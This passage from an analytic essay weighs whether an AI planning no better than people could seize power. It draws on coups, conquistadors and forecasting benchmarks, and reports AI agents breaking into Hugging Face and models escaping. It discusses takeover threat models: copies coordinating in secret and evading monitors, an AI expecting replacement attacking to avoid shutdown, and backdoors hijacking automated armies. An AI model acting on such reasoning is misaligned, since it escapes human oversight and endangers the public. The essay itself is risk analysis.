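Yoon kept the decree secret by telling almost nobody. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, he called in six ministers that night to inform them, then summoned six more to reach a quorum for a cabinet meeting. Two of the second six couldn't arrive in time, and he never notified seven other ministers. The decree surprised even the United States, South Korea's main military ally, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korean ex-president Yoon appeals insurrection verdict* (2026). But the secrecy also meant that few officials had agreed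 in advance to help, and some units were slow or reluctant to act against the lawmakers.

Yoon also seems to have misjudged North Korea. Courts have found that he ordered drone flights over the country in October 2024 to provoke it and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). North Korea did not attack. Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish North Korea had sent south.

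A better planner would have occupied the legislature before going on television. An even better one would probably have dropped the plan, since the opposition controlled the legislature and many soldiers did not want to fight civilians. Greater foresight might therefore have prevented the attempt rather than made it succeed.

These four cases give a biased picture of why plots fail. They are famous because they were dramatic and because trials and memoirs left detailed accounts. It is also easy to find a wrong assumption after any failure. Successful plots contain similar mistakes, but historians have less reason to dwell on them.

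In July 1952, Nasser's officers brought their coup in Egypt forward because the government had learned of it. One unit then mistakenly set out an hour early. It reached army headquarters while the senior commanders were meeting there to organise a response, and captured them. If the coup had failed, historians could have blamed exposure and poor coordination, as in Turkey. To measure how much planning errors matter, researchers would have to count them in successful coups as well as failed ones, but the main coup lists don't record them.

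### What happens to people who fail

Yoon has little prospect of trying again. The Supreme Court made a seven-year sentence final in July 2026, and in December an appeals court reduced his sentence over the drone flights from 30 years to 23. He has also appealed his life sentence for leading the insurrection. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that prosecutors are asking for the death penalty and that the court will rule on 26 January 2027.

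The German plotters fared worst. A firing squad shot Stauffenberg within hours, and the regime later arrested about 7,000 people and executed 4,980, of whom roughly 200 had taken part in the conspiracy. Turkish courts sentenced many of the plotters there to life in prison. The Soviet plotters went to prison, but the Russian parliament amnestied them in February 1994.

Other planners who failed went on to rule their countries.

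| Planner | Failed attempt | What happened next | How they later took power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsheviks | Armed demonstrations in Petrograd, July 1917 | Leaders arrested, Lenin in hiding | Seized the capital that autumn |
| Adolf Hitler | Munich putsch, November 1923 | Five-year sentence, released in December 1924 | Appointed chancellor in January 1933 |
| Fidel Castro | Attack on the Moncada barracks, July 1953 | 15-year sentence, amnesty in May 1955 | Won a guerrilla war in January 1959 |
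| Hugo Chávez | Military coup, February 1992 | Two years in prison, then released | Won an election in December 1998 |

The Bolsheviks may not belong in the table, because some historians think their leaders were trying to control a protest that had begun without them.

The authorities let all four recover. In late summer 1917, the Russian government released Bolshevik prisoners and allowed workers to arm themselves because it needed help against General Lavr Kornilov, whom it suspected of planning a coup. In Venezuela, the government let Chávez appear on live television to tell his remaining troops to surrender. He said they had not achieved their objectives "for now", and the broadcast made him famous. Hitler also used his trial as a platform.

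None of the four won by repeating the failed plan. Hitler and Chávez switched to elections. Castro first led fewer than 200 men in a failed attack on a barracks. Most of the 82 men who came with him from Mexico in 1956 were soon dead, captured or scattered, but he then had two years in the mountains to rebuild. The Bolsheviks tried force in the capital again, but only after they had won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, the councils that many soldiers and workers obeyed.

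Whether plotters get a second attempt depends partly on how the defender responds. For an AI, the equivalent of an amnesty would be developers keeping the system running after a failed attempt, or never finding some of its copies.

The four winners show that recovery is possible, but they are in the table because they recovered, so it can't show how often that happens. The Turkish colonel Talat Aydemir tried a second time and failed again, and a second group of Venezuelan officers failed in November 1992. The later edition of Powell and Thyne's data lists 246 failed attempts. Even if the leaders of 20 of them had eventually taken power, only 8 percent would have recovered.

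The major coup lists don't show how often failed plotters are executed, imprisoned or exiled. The Cline Center records the fate of deposed leaders, but the description of its data mentions nothing similar for plotters. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* defines a count of deaths that includes executions of plotters and of ousted leaders. The count can't separate executions of failed plotters from deaths in the fighting, and it omits prison and exile. *Coups and Regimes* says that failed plotters risk prison, exile or death, and plausibly concludes that nobody would attempt a coup without some assurance of success. It gives no figures for how many plotters suffered each fate.

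Without those figures, we can't say how much plotters usually lose when they fail, so it is hard to estimate how likely success must be before they will try. Plotters who succeed can be punished too. Chun Doo-hwan took power in South Korea through a coup in 1979, and in 1996 a court sentenced him to death, partly for that coup. He received a presidential pardon and left prison in late 1997.

### Small forces against large states

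The coup lists may also underestimate what a small group can do. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He uses three European commanders of the early sixteenth century as examples.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, promised the emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, and took him hostage when they met. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured several important ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

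Kokotajlo thinks Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso had better weapons than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better ones. They also knew little about the places they attacked, and the conquerors often fought among themselves. He suggests they had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy because Spaniards and Portuguese had already spent decades conquering unfamiliar peoples. If a small lead was enough for them, an AI might not need nanobots or superhuman persuasion. It might instead help one human faction to win by advising it, and end up in control. Kokotajlo notes he is not a historian and that three cases can't prove anything about AI.

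In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror starts small, and each victory brings new allies for the next battle. People join the claimant they expect others to join, much as officers do in Singh's account of coups.

#### Local allies

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army that took the city.

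Historians have increasingly emphasised the role of local allies in the Spanish conquests. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. The Tlaxcalans, for instance, joined the Spaniards to pursue their own aims against the Aztecs. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that local people saw a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

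Kokotajlo's description of conquest as alliance-building still holds despite this criticism. But the cases show a small party joining a very large coalition and later taking control of it, rather than a tiny force defeating a large one. That precedent is also alarming, though in a different way. To repeat it, an AI would need a deep conflict to exploit and allies who underestimated it. The Spaniards also kept many local rulers in place for years, so their early control was less complete than the word "conquest" suggests.

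None of the three won in a single attack, either. In the summer of 1520, Cortés fought his way out of Tenochtitlan at night with heavy losses, and he needed almost a year to return in strength. The Spanish did not fully control the Inca lands until 1572. These commanders survived setbacks and learned as they went, so their success is weak evidence about the chances of a planner who must get everything right the first time.

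#### Disease

Commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason the American conquests succeeded. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths started a civil war. Barnett cited estimates that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years.

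Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso at all, and that even a 90 percent loss would not have made the sides equal. A region with 10,000 times as many people as the force conquering it would still have 1,000 times as many after such a loss. Barnett answered that an epidemic also kills commanders, disables survivors and leaves people unable to coordinate, so a society that loses 90 percent of its members loses far more than 90 percent of its strength.

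Kokotajlo thought the dispute depended on whether the Spaniards would have found allies without the epidemic. The timing in Mexico supports his side, because Cortés had already seized the emperor and allied with the Tlaxcalans before smallpox spread. Barnett has the stronger case in Peru, where the disease had caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo initially added the caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three history books. He had published his expectations in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* before reading them, which makes selective reading harder, but he was still judging his own argument.

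*Conquerors* (2016), a review of Roger Crowley's history of the Portuguese empire, confirms that Afonso's case avoids the problem of disease. But he captured ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. StrategyPage's review of Jason Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* says that between about 1500 and 1800 Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small coastal footholds. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that slightly better weapons and cunning were enough.

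#### Technology

Another commenter quoted a military historian who thinks Native American armies were thousands of years behind Eurasian armies in technology. On this view, steel, horses or disciplined infantry would each probably have been decisive. The same historian thinks Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean because of how local ships were built. If he is right, the conquerors had a large lead, and an AI with a small lead could not expect similar results.

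Kokotajlo replied that he also considered technology the main factor, but doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He pointed out that many Spaniards swapped metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped them out several times. Both sides may be partly right, since a large advantage in open battle is less useful to a small group trapped inside a hostile city.

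#### The conquerors nobody remembers

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked only famous successes. He argued that three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a few decades can't be coincidence, and that there had not been many failures. He also said that before he found Afonso, he had predicted there would be a third case.

But a Macmillan history textbook lists several Spanish expeditions in North America that failed. Calusa Indians killed Juan Ponce de León in Florida in 1521. Sickness and local resistance destroyed the settlement Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded in Georgia in 1526. Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition of 1528 ended in shipwreck. In 1539 Hernando de Soto set out with more than 600 men to find another Peru, and died without finding one.

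Dyck's review adds the case of Pedro de Alvarado, who tried to take the northern Inca empire in 1534. He lost many people in the snow of the Andes, then found that a rival Spaniard had arrived first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556, but their colony failed. *Extending Conquest History* suggests that the project may have been too big.

These six failures and Kokotajlo's three successes would give a success rate of one in three, but that figure is nearly worthless because both lists are hand-picked. Most of the six never met an empire they could capture, and Kokotajlo says the Americas had no others on the scale of the Aztecs and the Incas. If he is right, Cortés and Pizarro between them toppled both of the very large states there, but two cases are too few to give a success rate.

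The failures are a better test of Kokotajlo's explanation. De Soto had served under Pizarro in Peru, and Alvarado had been one of Cortés's captains in Mexico. Both had the experience that Kokotajlo credits for the conquerors' cunning, and de Soto had more than three times as many men as Pizarro. But de Soto failed where there was no emperor to seize, and Alvarado failed where someone else had already seized the emperor. So the victims' circumstances probably mattered at least as much as the conquerors' skill.

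A later essay, *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, uses Cortés to discuss rival AIs and acknowledges that the comparison depends on several assumptions. One is that some AIs would expect to grow weaker relative to others, which would give them a reason to act early even if their odds were poor.

### Bids for control of the world

Even the largest empires fell far short of ruling everyone. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter asked why conquest doesn't snowball until a single state controls the planet. Another estimated that large pre-industrial empires rarely exceeded about 60 million people. By the same estimate, the Mongol empire reached about 110 million, but it split in a war of succession within a generation. Kokotajlo suggested that distance makes communication harder and that a ruling group becomes less united as its enemies grow weaker and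 more remote. These are rough explanations from an online discussion, but they fit the familiar pattern of empires breaking up after their founders die.

No bid for control of the whole world has succeeded, but there have been so few that this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five independent planners, each with a 45 percent chance of success, would all fail about one time in 20. So would ten planners with a 26 percent chance each. A short run of failures can therefore rule out near-certain success, but not a substantial chance of it.

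It is also hard to decide who has tried to conquer the world. Alexander the Great and the Mongol khans are obvious candidates, although neither could have reached the Americas. Historians disagree about whether Hitler wanted to dominate the world or only Europe. A conqueror whose first campaign failed looks like an ordinary warlord, whatever his larger ambitions, so any list of famous attempts probably omits many that collapsed early. Past empires also depended on slow messengers and mortal founders. An AI whose copies could communicate instantly and outlive any person would have neither weakness, even if it planned no better than Alexander.

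## Measured foresight and single-attempt reliability of AI systems

The argument under test assumes an AI with the foresight of the best humans. The best AI forecasting systems of late 2026 predict public events a few months ahead about as accurately as skilled human forecasters do. There is much less evidence on how well AI systems predict people who are trying to defeat them, or on how often they complete a long plan without a mistake.

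### Forecasts compared with skilled humans

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

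ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on events.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance to an event that happens scores 0.04, while one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

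*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101. In Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters scored about 0.039 on market questions in April, and the best AI scored 0.059.

By July the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems was too small to detect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions. A test of whether superforecasters were more accurate overall gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with either equal accuracy or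 a modest human lead.

The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and plans a new human round this autumn.

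Another problem with market questions is that forecasters are given the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. A system could therefore score well by staying close to the price, which reflects what other people already think. Nobody trades on the success of a secret plot, so a plotter would have no price to copy.

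Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the old baseline by asking people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI systems forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It compared the professionals' combined forecast with a top bot team's, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, they had scored −20.03.

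Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In September, though, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens such wins to exhibition matches.

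AI forecasts are also fast and cheap. A panel of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company sells a ten-minute forecast for a few dollars. An AI planner could check thousands of versions of a plan, but that wouldn't expose a mistaken assumption shared by all the forecasts.

### Predicting the effects of a plan

A coup plotter needs to know whether the defence minister would join him if he arrested the president tonight, not just whether the minister will still be in office next year. The first question requires a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first.

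Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved since then but are still behind top superforecasters, and they are working on a new benchmark.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose coups that begin at night usually succeed, but only because careful plotters prefer to act then. A forecaster could correctly predict that the next night-time coup will probably succeed, yet a careless plotter would gain nothing by moving his coup to 3 a.m.

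To study this, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with historical events. Opponents make the problem harder because they respond to what they learn. A minister who hears about a plot may arrest the plotters, whereas forecasting Tesla's deliveries doesn't change them.

ForecastBench includes conflict questions based on ACLED, but the institute's July results combine them with questions about prices and economic statistics, so they don't show how well AI systems forecast conflict. Forecasting next month's violence in a country is also very different from predicting whether one battalion will obey an order.

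### Models that forecast coups

Political scientists and economists have built statistical models that estimate which countries are likely to have coups. The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a coup than to one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | Event forecast | Test period | AUC |
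|---|---|---|---|
| Beger and colleagues | Irregular change of leader, by month | 2012–2014 | 0.839 |
| Predictive Heuristics | Coup attempt, by year | 2010–2019 | 0.810 |
| Cebotari and colleagues | Coup attempt, by year | 2020–2022 | 0.878 |

Coups are so rare that even models with these high scores produce many false alarms. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, tested their model on 8 country-months in which a leader fell irregularly and 3,764 in which none did. The model's AUC was 0.839, which means that, on average, a month with an irregular change ranked below about 600 months without one.

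In practice, the model caught about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its warnings came within six months of a change. It gave Thailand a 6 percent risk for April to September 2014, the fifth highest in the world, and the Thai army seized power that May.

Predictive Heuristics, a website that published coup forecasts by two of the same researchers, also reports roughly the average share of warnings that prove correct, a measure that accounts for how rare coups are. For coup attempts, this share was 4.7 percent, about four times better than guessing, but that still means about 20 false alarms for each correct warning.

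*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024) presents a model built at the International Monetary Fund. Ten countries had coup attempts in the test period, and all but Myanmar were among the 25 that the model rated most at risk. The model mostly picked up lasting weaknesses such as poverty and poor governance. It wasn't meant to predict the immediate triggers, which the paper describes as quite random. In Niger in 2023, the reported trigger was the dismissal of the head of the presidential guard.

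A plotter may know about such a trigger even if it isn't in a statistical model's data, so the models' poor timing doesn't show that a planner would also have poor timing. In addition, the models estimate whether a coup will happen, not whether it would succeed if someone tried, which is the planner's main question. Predictive Heuristics forecasts successful and failed coups separately, with similar accuracy (0.781 and 0.800), but both forecasts depend on whether an attempt happens at all.

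Models also work only for the kinds of event in their data. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project covering 150 countries, missed the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 and the attack on Brazil's government buildings two years later. An AI takeover would resemble past coups less than either attack did.

### Long tasks and the first try

Good forecasts don't help a planner who can't carry out the plan. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often an AI succeeds at each one. An AI's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the AI completes in half its attempts.

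*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, where 16 hours is the longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take a human, so the AI may finish them much faster.

The 80 percent horizon, the length of task that an AI completes four times in five, can be much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes.

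If an AI made mistakes at the same rate on long tasks as on short ones, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was about a tenth. The gap is wider because the length of a task is only a rough guide to how hard the AI finds it. An AI can complete some tasks that take a person a day and fail others that take ten minutes, so its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A planner who wanted a high chance of success would have to choose a task much shorter than the 50 percent horizon.

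METR fits a curve in which each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same proportion. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and uses two invented rates of decline. The second rate gives roughly the gap METR found for Opus 4.5.

| Required chance of success | Task length if each doubling halves the odds | Task length if each doubling cuts the odds by a third |
|---|---|---|
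| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last row extrapolates the curve well beyond what the tests can establish, but it shows that a 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to reliable performance.

Plans with several steps have the same problem. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. At 99 percent per step it is about 90 percent, and at 90 percent per step it is about 35 percent.

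The same arithmetic applies to human plans. Ten independent steps that each work 93 percent of the time would all work about half the time, which is roughly the historical success rate of coups. Real steps are rarely independent, though. If each of the ten steps has a 95 percent chance of working, independence would give the plan about a 60 percent chance of success. If the same mistake would ruin several steps, failures cluster and the plan does better than that. However the steps depend on each other, the chance that they all work must lie between 50 and 95 percent.

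If five of the ten steps allow an independent second try, the overall chance rises from 60 to about 76 percent. An AI could rehearse some of its preparations many times before acting, so the limit applies most strictly to the steps after the overt move. Those steps are also the least like METR's tests. In a software task, the AI can often run the program, see the error and fix it, and nobody is trying to make the program fail.

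### Strategy games and war games

Strategy games do include opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played 21 simulated nuclear crises as the leaders of rival powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, each player forecast the other's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both players moved simultaneously. Actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, which had a value of 1,000.

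| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error without a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 points |

The models often predicted each other fairly well when a game had no fixed end. Deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 played, and its opponents didn't adjust. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the second-last turn and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. As Axelrod warned, an opponent's behaviour at low stakes is a poor guide to what it will do at high stakes.

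Some of the surprises came from chance rather than poor judgement. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident rule made its chosen action more extreme. In one of those games, Gemini had forecast a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, so the forecast was closer to GPT-5.2's choice than to the outcome.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. This is a reason to doubt that an AI would hold back when its odds are poor, although a model's behavior as a leader in a game is weak evidence of what it would do when the consequences are real. Payne also couldn't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline. Each pair of models played only one to five games in each condition, so the win rates are rough.

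The models played only each other, so the results can't show how they would do against people. In an earlier experiment summarised in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight agents, each representing a country, chose from 27 actions over a simulated two-week crisis. They escalated in every scenario, in no predictable pattern. Payne describes another earlier study, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and didn't adapt meaningfully to different kinds of opponent. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

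AI has done better against people in a game with fixed rules. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them, and finished in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than once. Cicero combined a language model with a planning system trained for that game. It could learn the rules and typical strategies from many thousands of earlier games, but there is no comparable record of AI takeovers to learn from.

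Defenders outside games have more at stake and can call for help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. In August, an investigation by METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

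## What the human record implies for an AI that plans no better than people

Human plotters who try to take power in a single attempt often fail, so this part of the argument is well supported. It is less certain that an AI with the same foresight would succeed about as often, that it would lose a lot by failing, or that it would therefore hold back or quite possibly fail.

### Would the limits on human plotters bind AIs?

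Some sceptics object that talk of "the AI" launching a coup treats a vast number of separate systems as one agent. They argue that copies of a future model would have to agree on a plan, hide it, win a conflict and govern afterwards, as human plotters must. They add that laws and norms would restrain the copies, and that most would have easier ways to get what they want.

The usual reply is that copies of a model are much easier to coordinate than officers. They share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, so they probably have similar goals. Carlsmith thinks this is likely but not guaranteed. Each copy might want power only for itself, as clones of a ruthless egoist would, and developers could monitor messages between the copies.

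The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is some evidence of how readily AI agents would join an attack. About 58 percent of OpenAI's agents joined, whereas the Turkish coup plotters of 2016 mobilized about 1.5 percent of the armed forces. But a Turkish officer risked prison, while the agents were taking a hacking test and had no comparable reason to stay out. About 500 of them still didn't join, so even agents from one developer in one test didn't all act together.

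Copies of itself would probably help an AI most with secrecy. By the CIA officer's estimate for resistance cells, replacing seven of ten recruits with copies would cut the risk of an informer from 50 to 19 percent. But developers can read far more of what an AI writes than the police can overhear in a barracks.

Laws and norms are less reassuring. They restrain people who have absorbed them or who fear punishment. If an AI would obey the law even when breaking it served its goals better, its developers have already solved most of the alignment problem.

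### Would poor odds deter an AI?

According to Carlsmith, an AI would seek power against its developers' wishes only if it could make plans and stick to them, and considered plans that involve seizing power. It would also have to care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes would not have time to benefit from taking over a government.

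The AI must also judge seizing power worthwhile, given its alternatives. Carlsmith identifies four factors in that judgment, each of which affects how likely success must be before the AI would try.

| Factor | What it measures | Effect on the attempt threshold if it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good the AI's best option is if it doesn't seek power | Raises it |
| Ambition | How much the AI values the power it would win | Lowers it |
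| Inhibition | How much the AI dislikes what it would have to do to win | Raises it |
| Failure aversion | How much the AI dislikes trying and failing | Raises it |

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Suppose keeping her job is worth 60 to her, the money is worth 100, failure is worth 0, and her dislike of lying and stealing takes 20 off the value of success. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 60/80, or 75 percent, so she doesn't. Without scruples her threshold would be 60 percent, and she still wouldn't steal. If she hated her job and valued it at only 30, her threshold would be 30/80, or about 38 percent, and she would steal despite her scruples.

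Developers could try to change what an AI wants, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or what it can do and stands to gain, which he calls option control. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. Carlsmith thinks debates about AI safety focus too much on extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with unlimited power.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel, Dmitri Gallow, David Thorstad, Matthew Barnett and others with earlier, similar objections to the classic argument. A commenter quotes Thorstad's version, which is that more power would help a toddler or a toad get what it wants, but it doesn't follow that either will try to disempower humanity.

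Another commenter argues that an AI might not attempt a takeover even if it would be easy. An AI capable of seizing the world could also become very rich through legal trade, so seizing everything might add little. If trade would give the AI 95 percent of what a takeover would, and failure would be worth nothing, an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 95 percent. In the historical record, the only group of human plotters with odds that good is the few sitting leaders who used the most successful methods of extending their rule.

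The reply in the same discussion is that an AI's values might overlap so little with ours that its best peaceful option would be worth almost nothing to it, which would put its threshold close to zero. Carlsmith's view lies between these. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The historical record can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what future AIs want.

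An AI might also gain control without making an attempt in the sense used here. One participant imagines AIs that spread an ideology until people willingly submit to them, or that get politicians to legalise the pollution from their factories. The commenter who made the trading argument concedes that it doesn't cover a lawful and peaceful transfer of power, and coup lists don't cover one either. The closest human cases are leaders' attempts to stay in office by changing the rules, which succeed about three times in four.

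### An AI that expects replacement

Developers regularly replace their models, and an AI with goals they didn't intend may expect them to retrain it or shut it down. If that would be as bad for the AI as a failed takeover attempt, any chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile for it. The risk of failure would then give it no more reason to wait than it gives a plotter who expects to be arrested tomorrow.

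This conclusion depends on the AI having nothing to lose by failing. If it cares about some outcome in the world and expects later models to share its goals, a clumsy attempt would make developers more wary of those models, so failure would be worse than being retired without making an attempt. An AI that expected its successors to have different goals would have less reason to hold back.

Developers could also try to make waiting more attractive, for example by promising to preserve retired models or to reward AIs that cooperate. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts this would work, because the AI would have to prefer a fair reward for its help over its chance at a takeover. That doubt is reasonable if the AI has a good chance of success, but an AI with a 5 percent chance might be much easier to satisfy.

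A low success rate wouldn't make desperate AIs safe. If ten AIs each act on 10 percent odds, the expected number of successes is one, the same as if two AIs each wait for 50 percent odds before acting.

### Would failures warn people?

Some people find the prospect of early, badly planned attempts reassuring. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player who charged in before his team was ready, argues that faulty AIs could guarantee "warning shots", failures alarming enough to make people act. According to the paper, new models will probably keep making things up now and then. Even if the best model stopped, cheap imitations would still say and do foolish things, and high intelligence doesn't stop people from acting foolishly.

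*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI judges its own chances fairly accurately, but an AI that overestimated them would also act too soon.

How much warning people get depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If each has a 10 percent chance, an average of nine fail before one succeeds. If each has a 50 percent chance, half the time the first attempt succeeds without warning. So the warning argument works well for AIs with poor odds but not for AIs whose odds resemble those of the average coup plotter.

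People also have to respond to the warnings. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people around 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. When AIs did such things, it says, the response was "a collective shrug", partly because the incidents were rare and took place in contrived laboratory tests.

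The Hugging Face attack hit a real company and was not a laboratory scenario. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that this and other escapes have increased concern about how companies use AI models internally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the attack a warning shot and urged the US government to act. The Center for AI Safety expects AI capabilities to advance much faster than computer security, which could take years to improve enough to contain AIs reliably. It thinks more models may escape unless developers deliberately slow down.

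It is too early to tell whether these incidents will make a later attempt harder. They also don't show that people would be warned of a more careful plot. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that an AI takeover, like a covert human conspiracy, might give very few detectable signs beforehand.

### AIs with posts of their own

AIs that work inside governments, armies and companies may be more like senior insiders, who succeed 76 percent of the time, than like outsiders, who succeed 29 percent of the time.

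*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated armies could make coups more likely. Someone could use political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders or a cyberattack to take control of the AI systems that run such an army. Unlike bombing, hacking can let an attacker use the enemy's force instead of just destroying it. A group outside the state might also build its own automated army.

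In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 46), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts Singh's view that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a tenth of an army could win if the rest believed that everyone else had already joined. He thinks it would also be enough for 10 percent of AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

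In a coup, a force that does nothing helps whoever moved first, which is a good argument against programming military AIs to stand aside when they are unsure who is in charge.

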